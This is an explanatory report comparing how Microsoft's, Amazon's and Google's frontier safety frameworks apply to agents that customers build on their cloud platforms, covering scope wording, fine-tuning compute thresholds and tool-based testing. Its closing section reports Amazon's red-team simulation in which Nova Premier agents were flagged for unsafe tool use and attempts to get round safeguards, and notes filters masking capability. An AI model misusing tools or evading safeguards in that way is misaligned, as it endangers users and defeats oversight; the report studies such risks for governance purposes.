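# Whether Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's frontier safety frameworks cover their own agent-building platforms

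## Safety frameworks, agent-building platforms and the companies' two roles

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making a biological weapon, and when it will add safeguards or withhold a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each publish one. All three are also hyperscalers, or very large cloud computing providers, and other businesses use their clouds to build AI agents, which are systems in which a model plans steps and uses tools to act for a user. Many of those agents run on models that neither the customer nor the cloud company trained. The frameworks were developed mainly with models in mind, and whether they also cover an agent that a customer has built depends on who made the model, how the company tested it and what the customer added.

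### What a framework contains

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory pledged to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. By December 2025, four more companies had signed, and METR counted twelve published frameworks across the industry.

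The pledge, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA (2024), is voluntary. Signatories agree to assess the risks of their frontier models and systems, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The wording could cover agents, since an agent is a system in any ordinary sense and signatories are also meant to consider the context in which they deploy a model. But the pledge concerns "their" models and systems, and it does not specify whether a model that a company merely hosts is one of its own.

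The frameworks that followed mostly share the same structure. A company first names its risk domains, the few kinds of catastrophe it will watch for. In each domain it sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must review the model further, mitigate the risk or refuse to release the model. Microsoft, for example, grades models as low, medium, high or critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model rates "high" if it gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known weapon.

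Evaluators then test the model, using prompting, tools or extra training to try to bring out everything it can do. They call this elicitation, and a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. If the model crosses a threshold, the company has two main kinds of mitigation. It can protect the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and it can restrict what users can get out of the model. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model.

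The following description of the three companies comes from METR's December 2025 comparison. All three provide for updates to their frameworks, so the details may become outdated.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Frontier Safety Framework (from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory) |
| Risk domains | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
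| Thresholds | Four qualitative risk levels | Critical Capability Thresholds | Critical Capability Levels |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes |

Google's list is the longest, and it is the only one with a separate entry for misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. This is an obvious concern once a model can take actions as well as answer questions.

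These commitments may not bind companies tightly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54 per cent, three times the current median, which puts the median at about 18 per cent. It will therefore probably be unclear how some parts of these frameworks apply to a particular agent.

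### How a customer builds an agent

An agent-building platform is a cloud service for assembling, running and managing agents. For example, a freight company might want an agent to check carriers' invoices against delivery records and dispute the wrong ones. The freight company is the builder, and its work has five steps on all three platforms, though the menus differ.

It chooses a model from the platform's catalogue and writes instructions in ordinary language on what counts as a wrong invoice, how large a discrepancy to ignore and when to ask a person. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, credits agents' flexibility to this step, in which people give them "intentions and goals".

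The third step is to connect tools and data. Without them, a model can only produce output such as text or images. The builder can give it web search, a place to run code, control of a computer's screen and keyboard, or access to the firm's own records, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. AWS now sells a service called Context that links a customer's databases and document stores into one map of the business for agents to consult, according to El Español's *AWS se centra en el control de los agentes IA* (2026).

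Permissions then determine which of those connections the agent may use, and in whose name. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), an agent on Google's platform can sign in to other services either as itself or on behalf of the person using it. For the freight company, permissions separate an agent that reads invoices from one that cancels payments, though both may use the same model.

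Last, the builder deploys the agent. The platform then runs it, stores its memory between sessions and records its activity. Google lets a single operation run for up to seven days.

The model's developer normally finishes its pre-release safety tests before the freight company picks a tool or grants a permission, so the evaluators have to guess which tools and permissions builders will add.

### What the three companies sell, and whose models they offer

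Microsoft has two main agent-building products. Copilot Studio is for business users who would rather not program, while Microsoft Foundry, with its Foundry Agent Service, is for developers. Documents from before November 2025 call Foundry "Azure Foundry" or "Azure AI Foundry". Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported the new name and the addition of Anthropic's Claude models alongside OpenAI's GPT models. Microsoft also added models from Cohere and NVIDIA in November 2025. A Guide to Cloud (2026) put the full catalogue at more than 11,000 models in mid-2026, though it is a personal blog and so a weak source for the number. Microsoft (2025) confirmed that Claude is also available in Copilot Studio.

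Amazon's catalogue is Amazon Bedrock, and its services for running agents are called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) describes these services, which include memory, quality checks and a policy layer that sits outside the agent's code and blocks unauthorised actions. At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS added further controls for agents, including IAM for Agents, which gives every agent a verifiable identity.

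Forrester's *What We Saw At AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) likened AWS to a "grocery store for AI models", with Amazon's own Nova family as the store brand. AWS then offered eighteen fully managed open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They included models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, as well as the Chinese Kimi and MiniMax models. OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, which customers cannot download, came later. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had required developers to use Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for most OpenAI services. The two firms revised that deal in April 2026, and a day later Amazon offered GPT-5.4 on Bedrock in preview, as Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported. By September, AWS (2026) had announced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the service. The headline of an October roundup from AWS (2026) named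 both Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Amazon's own Nova 2.5 Sonic.

Google made the largest name change. In April 2026 it renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) describes this as a significant rebranding that combined model selection and agent building with newer tools for governance and security. Vertex AI Agent Engine, which runs agents, is now Agent Runtime, and Vertex AI Studio is now Agent Studio. The model catalogue is still called Model Garden. In November 2026 Google Cloud added several Gemini 4 models to the platform. In the same weeks it also added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, three Muse models from Meta and a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

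Each company has two roles. As a developer, it trains its own models, which are called first-party models when it sells them on its own platform. As a host, it offers third-party models made by other firms. Amazon has Nova and, since December 2026, an open-weight model named Ergo; Google has Gemini. Microsoft is less obviously a developer, because the models it promoted most for Foundry came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it publishes its framework as a developer and METR lists it as one.

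The two roles can also fall to different companies. When a builder picks one of Google's open-weight models on Bedrock, Google is the developer and Amazon is the host. OpenAI's models are on both Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms, so three companies, each with its own framework, may be involved with the same model. An agent can also be managed through one company's platform while it runs on another's. Google has a gateway in limited preview that lets customers govern agents running on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's control plane for Foundry also shows agents from external platforms, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

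Many customers are in this position. Bedrock had more than 300,000 active customers in October 2026, and spending on it had grown more than tenfold since the start of the year. Both figures are AWS's own, reported from re:Invent by Valora Analitik (2026), a Colombian business outlet. They cover all uses of Bedrock, so the number of agents could be much smaller or much larger.

### Four questions that test coverage

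A framework covers an agent when it requires the company to assess, mitigate or withhold something because of that agent or its underlying model. Four questions check for this. Taking them in order saves effort, because there is little point in asking how good the company's tests were if its framework leaves the model out altogether.

1. Who developed the model? Amazon's rule on thresholds, as METR quotes it, applies when "an Amazon frontier model" crosses one. If the freight company builds on Nova, Amazon is both developer and host. If it chooses Claude on the same platform, Anthropic has its own safety policy for the model, and the builder has to find out whether Amazon's framework asks anything of Amazon as host.

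2. Does the framework count it as a frontier model? Definitions vary. The Seoul signatories mean general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a bar that rises each time a better model appears. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from an Oxford research group, defines frontier AI by whether its capabilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, which could take in a model some way behind the leaders. Ergo shows the difficulty. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) advertises it as a "frontier open-weights model", yet in Amazon's own coding test it solved 65.4 per cent of the tasks against 85.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by Valora Analitik's account. A coding score does not measure help with weapons, and an advertisement does not decide what a safety framework includes.

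3. Did the tests include tools like those the agent has? All three companies state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. The match with a given agent need not be exact. If evaluators gave the model a code environment and a search engine and let it work for days, their results tell the freight company a good deal about an agent with fewer tools and less time. Results from plain question-and-answer sessions tell it very little about an agent that can log in to a payment system.

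4. Does the framework require anything after the agent is deployed? The word "deployment" causes trouble here, because it refers to two events. A developer deploys a model when it releases it; a builder deploys an agent, perhaps months later, with tools of its own choosing. The Seoul signatories promise to assess risk across the whole life of a model or system, and METR finds that companies commonly plan evaluations after release as well as before. A company can carry out every one of those evaluations on the model and never look at the freight company's agent. For the agent to count, the framework would need a trigger that a builder's work can set off, such as a new tool, a sharp gain in ability or a report of misuse.

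## Which models each framework says it covers

Each company's framework has a few sentences on who must have developed a model for it to be covered and whether it counts as a frontier model. Some of these are in footnotes, appendices or glossaries. Microsoft and Google have rewritten theirs since METR's December 2025 comparison, so it helps to check the edition before studying the wording.

### The current editions

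Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025 and revised it in February 2026. The revision added two risk domains, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and changed the rule on which models Microsoft tests. Microsoft has committed to discussing improvements at least once every twelve months and publishing any material revision within 30 days of adopting it. It does not appear to have issued another edition since February 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* mentions an update to the company's approach to frontier risks over the past year, but the February revision would account for that.

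Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind still listed it as the newest of four versions in late July, and Rijo (2026) reported the same on 23 September in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Version 3.1 moved misalignment from its own domain into the machine-learning research domain. It also added a glossary, where Google defines a frontier model.

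Amazon's framework dates from February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Amazon promised to "revisit this Framework at least annually and update it as necessary", but there is no sign of a second edition. The copy on its research website in April 2026 had no version number or change log, and METR listed no later edition in December 2025. Amazon may have reviewed the text and decided that nothing needed changing, which its promise allows, but an outsider cannot distinguish this from a missed review. Amazon also promised updates after "significant technological developments", and the text predates both Ergo and the arrival of OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock.

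### Microsoft and "any model"

Microsoft tests models in two stages. The first, a leading indicator assessment, scores a model on benchmarks for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use, that tend to come before dangerous ones. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper capability assessment, where evaluators look for the dangerous abilities themselves and rate the model from low to critical. A model that skips the first stage never gets a rating, so most of the framework depends on which models Microsoft screens.

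Since February 2026, Microsoft has had two criteria for screening a model. The first covers "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and Microsoft gives the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California and New York as examples of such laws. The second applies when Microsoft "substantially fine-tunes first- or third-party models". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

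The phrase "any model" is not limited by developer, so read literally it includes models that Microsoft only hosts. If one of those laws applies to a Claude model on Foundry, Microsoft would have to screen it before deployment and at least every six months afterwards. A freight company that built its invoice agent on Claude would then be using a model tested by both Microsoft and Anthropic. Microsoft's explanation of why screening is needed also supports this reading. It cites "the wide range of models being developed, used, and deployed by Microsoft", and a company can use and deploy a model it did not make.

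However, taken literally, the phrase would require Microsoft to screen every powerful model in the world, including those it has never sold, so it must mean only models with some connection to Microsoft. The dispute is over whether hosting a model is enough or whether Microsoft must have developed it.

Under the narrow reading, the framework covers a model only if Microsoft developed it. The most direct evidence is in an appendix, where Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". The wording describes the framework as a whole, which suggests that the limit applies to every risk domain. However, the sentence appears only under loss of control and harmful manipulation, two risks that Microsoft is still working out how to test, so one could argue that it limits only those domains. A passing remark in an appendix is also weak support for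 a rule about scope, and this one is incomplete because the framework includes some third-party models that Microsoft has fine-tuned.

The testing procedure is better evidence that Microsoft's framework is meant for models it develops itself. Microsoft screens a model during pre-training (the initial phase, in which a model learns from a large body of data), again when pre-training ends, after post-training and before deployment. A host can normally do only the last of these, because it receives the model after the developer has finished training it. Microsoft also promises to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. As a host, it could withdraw Claude from Foundry but could not pause Anthropic's development of it.

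The fine-tuning clause also makes more sense on the narrow reading, in which Microsoft screens only its own models. The clause is then needed to set the point at which Microsoft has changed another firm's model so much that it should be responsible for the result. If "any model" included every powerful model on Foundry, Microsoft would already be screening most of the relevant third-party models, and the clause would add little.

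The first edition also suggests that the framework does not cover models Microsoft only hosts. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) provided for screening of "any model that teams at Microsoft are optimizing for frontier capabilities", any model that Microsoft otherwise expected to have them, and any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training. Its chapter on evaluation had no rule for fine-tuned or third-party models. The change log for 2026 records that Microsoft aligned the scope with regulations and added a definition of substantially fine-tuned models, but it does not mention hosted models. Extending the framework to the powerful models in a catalogue of thousands would have been the largest change in the revision, so the log would probably have mentioned it.

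The text therefore supports the narrow reading, that the framework covers only Microsoft's own models and other firms' models that Microsoft has heavily retrained. Some doubt remains because Microsoft could have written "any Microsoft model" but didn't, and because the scope now depends on whom the laws regulate. If a law placed frontier safety duties on companies that host models, the same sentence would cover more models. Until Microsoft clarifies the wording, the freight company cannot infer from these two words that Microsoft has screened Claude.

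The 2026 wording is firmer than the 2025 wording because Microsoft no longer relies on its own expectations to decide which models to screen. But it is vaguer about "frontier capabilities", which are still the condition for moving a model to the deeper assessment. A 2025 footnote defined them as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most general abilities. The 2026 edition has no such definition.

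### The one-third rule in numbers

Microsoft counts fine-tuning as substantial when it uses more than one third of the compute spent on the base model, the same fraction as in the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act. If the base compute of a third-party model is unknown, Microsoft uses 10^25 FLOP instead.

| Compute spent on the base model | Fine-tuning compute above which Microsoft screens the model |
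|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Unknown (third-party model) | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

If Microsoft takes a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further with 10^25, it adds a fifth of the original compute, and the rule does not apply. The rule does apply if Microsoft adds 2 × 10^25, or two fifths. If the developer had not disclosed the original compute, Microsoft would have to screen the model after only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, less than 7 per cent of the original. This default is therefore strict for the largest models. It would be lenient for a small one, but the footnote refers only to third-party frontier models. Microsoft does not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning count together.

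These quantities are far larger than any in ordinary agent building. When the freight company writes instructions for its agent or connects a database, it does no training, so *F* is zero. Running the agent uses compute, but the rule counts only compute used for fine-tuning, however long the agent runs.

Fine-tuning on the company's own records does add something to *F*. A common approximation is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the company has 10,000 old invoice disputes of 1,000 tokens each and trains a model with 100 billion parameters on them three times over. That makes 30 million tokens:

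6 × (10^11 parameters) × (3 × 10^7 tokens) = 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP.

The default trigger is about 185,000 times higher. To reach it with this model, the company would need to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens, or 5.6 billion disputes.

Choosing a smaller model would not help much. The number of parameters appears in both *F* and *B*, so it cancels out when the company trains the whole model. The company would still have to train on a third as many tokens as the developer did, or 5 trillion for a base model trained on 15 trillion.

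The plain wording applies "when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes" a model, so it would not cover a customer's fine-tuning, even with that much data and on Microsoft's servers.

Microsoft's rule on repeat assessments is worded more loosely and comes closer to covering its platform. Once a model has had a deeper assessment, Microsoft will repeat it after material changes to the deployed model's risk profile. One of its examples is "the ability to fine-tune the model", so opening a fine-tuning service for one of its own assessed models could require a new assessment. Another example is significant fine-tuning that might affect a tracked capability, and Microsoft does not specify who does the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on invoice disputes would probably not qualify, because it is unlikely to make a model better at building weapons or attacking infrastructure.

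### Amazon and models "developed by Amazon"

Amazon's wording is less ambiguous. Amazon describes its framework as a set of protocols for "frontier models developed by Amazon", and its central promise is not to deploy such models above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The governance chapter uses the same phrase for the tests required before deployment. Elsewhere Amazon refers to "an Amazon frontier model" or "our models". A few sentences mention frontier models without saying whose they are, but none contains a rule like Microsoft's "any model" rule that could extend the commitment to other firms' models.

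In December 2026, OpenAI announced that eligible customers would get early access through Bedrock to GPT-6.2 Cyber, a model it advertises as having "unprecedented cybersecurity capabilities", according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). Amazon has a threshold for this kind of ability. A model crosses it by giving a moderately skilled attacker material help, beyond other public research and tools, in finding valuable new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. Amazon would have had to test GPT-6.2 Cyber against that threshold before release if it had trained the model itself, but its commitment does not apply because OpenAI trained it, even though customers can reach the model through Bedrock.

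Amazon does not define "frontier", whether by a compute figure, by statute or by comparison with named models. It has applied the framework to Nova Premier, one of its proprietary models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, 2025) reported that the model was safe for public release under the company's Paris commitments.

It is harder to tell whether Ergo counts as a frontier model. Amazon (2026) attributes it to its Frontier Model Research team, so Amazon is clearly the developer. On Amazon's own coding test, whose tasks Amazon kept out of the training data, Ergo trailed Claude Opus 5.5 but beat the previous generation of proprietary models, GPT-5.5 (55.3 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.8 (40.8 per cent). On Terminal-Bench Science, it scored 21.3 against 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Without a definition of a frontier model, neither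 result settles the question, though it would be awkward for Amazon to sell Ergo as a frontier model and then not treat it as one under the safety framework. Amazon has promised to publish information about safety evaluations in a frontier model's documentation when it launches the model, so a builder can check there.

Amazon has no counterpart to the one-third rule for fine-tuning. It will re-evaluate a deployed model before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities", which most naturally refers to Amazon's own updates. If the freight company fine-tunes a copy of Nova on the vocabulary of carrier disputes, Nova does not change for anyone else. Before release, Amazon also trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers, but this safeguard doesn't involve checking what a customer later produces.

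Such safeguards matter more for Ergo because customers can download its weights and retrain it on their own hardware, where Amazon cannot re-evaluate the result. They can also run it without the prompt and answer filters that Amazon lists among its mitigations. For downloaded copies, Amazon has to do nearly all its safety work before release.

The framework's security material is broader. Amazon describes teams that look for abuse across AWS and "block or evict bad actors", and it requires every software and AI project at the company to pass a security and safety review. That requirement includes Bedrock, and the abuse teams could act against a customer who used an agent to commit crimes. But Amazon presents these as general company practices, and they do not require it to measure a hosted model or a customer's agent against its thresholds for severe risk.

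### Google and "other Google models"

Google's scope section limits the framework to severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". It does not mention a developer, so the phrase could describe Claude Fable 5.2 in Google's Model Garden as well as Gemini.

Google DeepMind's glossary defines frontier models more narrowly, as general models with high-impact capabilities whose agentic and reasoning abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". The word "other" implies that a frontier model must itself be a Google model, so Claude would not qualify by matching Gemini. The remaining definitions fit this reading, since they describe an external deployment as a release to entities outside Google and an internal one as a release restricted to Google's employees. Google DeepMind says this more plainly on its safety page: "We call our most powerful foundation models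 'frontier models'."

Because Google's models are compared with each other, a new Gemini model near the top of Google's range is a frontier model even if competitors are well ahead. An older model may no longer fit the definition once Google releases a much better one, even though it is as capable as before. The same test applies on any platform where a builder finds the model. Google's open-weight models on Bedrock meet the condition about who developed the model, but one that is far behind Gemini would not count as frontier. Google may still run a lighter check on such models to see whether they need a full assessment, but it does not commit to doing so.

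Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, though it may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a small group of trusted testers. It treats later versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

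Unlike Microsoft, Google sets no compute threshold, so a small amount of very effective training could in principle require a new assessment. But the rule concerns versions that Google releases. If the freight company fine-tunes Gemini and uses the result in its own agent, Google has not made a new external deployment. The framework has no clause on fine-tuning by customers.

Google's framework considers other firms' models when a Google model reaches a threshold for misuse. Google must then decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, and one factor is what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If a "(non-Google) publicly deployed model" has reached the same level with weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to increase the risk materially.

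Suppose a new Gemini model crosses the cyber threshold a month after another firm released an equally capable model with few safeguards. An attacker whom Gemini refused could use the other model, so Google might accept weaker safeguards on Gemini than it otherwise would. Google would still have to treat Gemini as above the threshold, because it measures how much a model helps attackers compared with a world without generative AI. It would also need to prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and have the case reviewed before release.

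This clause does not exclude models that Google hosts. A model from DeepSeek or Meta in Model Garden could therefore help justify the release of a Gemini model, even though the framework does not require Google to assess the hosted model. That is defensible for an open-weight model, which people can download whether or not Google offers it. It is harder to defend for a proprietary model that customers can reach only through its developer and a few hosts, because Google's hosting is part of what makes the model available. The clause also risks letting the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related problem, writing that its mitigations will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

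Google includes the clause among the factors for misuse but not in the corresponding list for machine-learning research and misalignment. In every domain, however, Google may consider how securely other firms protect similar models when it decides how well to protect its own weights.

Microsoft and Amazon make comparisons of this kind earlier in the process. When Microsoft decides how dangerous a model is, it considers what the model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's weapons and cyber thresholds require material help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Amazon gives internet search as an example, but other AI models could arguably count as tools. A competitor's model might therefore affect whether a Microsoft or Amazon model reaches a threshold.

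### The platforms and the clauses compared

None of the three frameworks names its company's agent-building platform. A search of the full documents finds no mention of Copilot Studio or Foundry in Microsoft's, Bedrock or AgentCore in Amazon's, or Vertex AI or the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in Google's. Amazon's omission is the most noticeable because its security appendix names many other AWS products, including individual tools for managing encryption keys and detecting intruders.

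Despite the omission, a framework that covers a model still covers it on an agent-building platform, as with Amazon's Nova on Bedrock. The omission matters in practice for events that happen only on the platform, such as the launch of a new connector or the freight company's decision to let its agent cancel payments, because none of the companies lists such events as a reason to test again. Microsoft's six-monthly screening does consider progress in "tooling", but it still screens the model.

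Microsoft's framework mentions builders mainly as readers of Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft promises them a summary of its test results and an account of remaining risks, and it expects the people integrating the model to evaluate some of those risks themselves. Rijo describes a similar position for advertisers who use Gemini, saying that Google's framework changes nothing inside their accounts but helps determine which models they can get.

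| | Microsoft, February 2026 | Amazon, February 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | "Any model" in scope of frontier laws, most plausibly Microsoft's own; also third-party models that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes | Models "developed by Amazon" | No developer in the scope section; the glossary compares frontier models with "other Google models" |
| Test for a frontier model | Scope of laws such as the EU AI Act | No definition | Abilities near or above those of Google's other models |
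| Fine-tuning by the company | Screening above one third of base compute, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if a third-party model's base compute is unknown | Re-evaluation before major updates that could meaningfully enhance capabilities | New full assessment if a material gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | No trigger under the one-third rule; offering the ability to fine-tune may prompt a new deeper assessment | Training to resist malicious fine-tuning; no test of the customer's result | No clause |
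| Before deployment | Screening, then a deeper assessment if the model shows frontier capabilities; mitigation if it rates high or critical | Capability and safeguards evaluations; no deployment above a threshold without appropriate safeguards | Full assessment before the first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk releases |
| After deployment | Screening at least every six months; new deeper assessment after material changes to the risk profile | Re-evaluation before major updates | Monitoring and incident reports may lead to an updated risk assessment |
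| Third-party model that the company only hosts | Probably outside the framework | Outside the release commitment | Outside the definition; may serve as a comparison for marginal risk |

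## Whether testing a company's own model covers the agents built on it

If the freight company builds its invoice agent on a first-party model that counts as a frontier model, the developer's framework requires tests of that model but not of the finished agent. The freight company must judge how far the test results apply to its agent, which depends on what tools the evaluators gave the model and what has changed since the tests.

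### What a model's results can tell a builder

Evaluators always test a model with some scaffolding, meaning an arrangement of instructions, tools and running time. Reassuring results from a test with strong scaffolding also apply to an agent with weaker tools, but a test in a chat window doesn't show the most that an agent able to run code could do.

Tools added after release raise the same problem. The freight company's IT department might reuse the agent to look for weaknesses in the firm's own network, adding a vulnerability scanner, a place to compile code and a loop that makes the model retry failed attempts. The model's weights would be unchanged, but with these additions it might find vulnerabilities that it never found in the evaluators' tests. The evaluators can allow for this by testing with better tools than builders currently have, or by acting while the model is still some way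 below a threshold.

Permission to cancel payments, by contrast, lets the agent do more damage without making the model any better at hacking or designing weapons, which are the kinds of ability the thresholds cover. An invoice agent is much more likely to cause harm by cancelling valid payments than by helping someone build a weapon. The freight company would learn little about that risk from even an excellent assessment under any of the three frameworks.

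### Testing with tools

Microsoft's framework is the most explicit about agents. It provides for tests with tools and plugins, and for tests in which several agents work on a task together. Builders use the same kinds of components in Copilot Studio and Foundry, so results from such tests should apply to many agents there, even if Microsoft's evaluators used different tools.

Google DeepMind seeks to test its models with added scaffolding and extra computing power so that it can also assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". It predicts those systems from its threat scenarios, so they are ones an attacker might build. This makes sense for severe risks, because a test with an attacker's tools is usually harder than one with an ordinary business tool such as an invoice database. But the prediction may be wrong, and the framework states an aim without guaranteeing that tests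 will include any particular set of tools.

Google allows for some error in its guess by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. These should warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google also calls for conservative evaluations because, it says, other people may work much harder than its own evaluators to draw out a model's abilities. It makes an exception for machine-learning research, where it does not expect any other group to try significantly harder than Google does.

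Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer bounds of what a model can do, followed by a safeguards evaluation to check whether the protections work. The first is an ambitious standard if Amazon applies it literally, because those outer bounds would include what the model can do with good tools. But the framework lists only general methods, such as benchmarks, expert attacks on the model and trials of how much it helps people, and does not specify any tools for the model. A builder has to read the assessment of a particular model to find out which tools it had during testing.

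### When a builder adds tools after release

Of the three companies, only Microsoft retests at a fixed interval, screening every six months. If better scaffolding has made the model generally more capable, the next screening should detect the change, but that could be almost six months after builders began using the scaffolding. The screening would probably never include a scanner that only the freight company has connected.

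Google's rule for a new full assessment applies to new versions of a model, and adding a customer's connector does not create a new version. Google may run its early tests more often if it judges from the pace of progress that its safety margin has become too thin. A general advance in agent tools could lead it to do so, but that is Google's decision. Otherwise, Google would depend on monitoring after release, and an incident might have to happen before it responds.

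Amazon's trigger is narrower because it requires a major update to the model itself, and a builder's scanner does not count as one. Without such an update, a model could be assessed only once in all the time it is sold on Bedrock. Built-in tools are a borderline case. Amazon introduced Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Pro in December 2025 with built-in web search and code execution. If it added a similar feature to a model already on sale, one could argue either that the model had gained a capability or that only its tools had changed.

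Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes continuous monitoring for misuse after release, using automated detection and content filters. This monitoring may block a dangerous request, but it doesn't measure whether new tools have made the model more capable.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in the tests | Tools, plugins and multi-agent setups | Scaffolding for the systems that its threat scenarios make likely | None specified |
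| Agent tools improve across the industry | Next six-monthly screening should reflect it | Google may test sooner | No trigger |
| One builder connects a powerful new tool | Unlikely to prompt a test | Unlikely, unless monitoring reveals a problem | No trigger |
| One builder grants a new permission | Outside the thresholds | Outside the thresholds | Outside the thresholds |

AWS recommends in its documentation for Nova 2 Lite that customers assess any AI service on their own content for each use case. The freight company can use old invoices to test its agent's ordinary performance this way. But it is unlikely to have the staff or legal protection to test whether the agent could help someone make nerve gas, so for severe risks it depends on what the developer has done.

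### Amazon's assessments of Nova

Amazon has published assessments of two Nova models, with enough detail for a builder to see what each model was given to work with in the tests. The first, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. It describes tests in each of the framework's three domains and concludes that the model was below every threshold.

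The biological result was closer to the threshold than that conclusion suggests. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, asked Nova Premier 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery methods, and three experts scored each answer. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the threshold for biological threats.

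The test most like an agent platform was a simulation in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a research goal. A separate red-teaming agent invented each scenario, and the copies had realistic tools, different roles and incomplete information. Other models then scored the copies' behaviour for unsafe tool use or attempts to get round safeguards. Over 100 rounds, they flagged 32.2 per cent of Nova Premier's agents for review, compared with 17.4 per cent for the earlier Nova Pro. They raised at least one flag in 56 per cent of the scenarios. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold.

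A stronger model given the same tools was flagged for questionable behavior almost twice as often. Amazon attributed the difference to the stronger model's capacity for more complex interactions, which may well be right. The scenarios were designed to provoke trouble, so the rates do not predict how an ordinary business agent would behave. But they illustrate that a model can stay below every threshold and still misuse its tools in ways a builder would want to know about.

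Amazon's framework separates a model's maximum ability from the effect of its safeguards, but some of the Nova Premier tests measured the two together. In one hacking challenge, content filters stopped the model before it finished an attack it had correctly outlined. METR, which reviewed the AI research tests, noticed that filters were active in the simulation and recommended repeating some tests without them. It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and that better prompts or modest fine-tuning were unlikely to change the result.

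Nova's filters also run on Bedrock, so testing the model with filters on fairly represents the product that builders use there, but it gives little indication of what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

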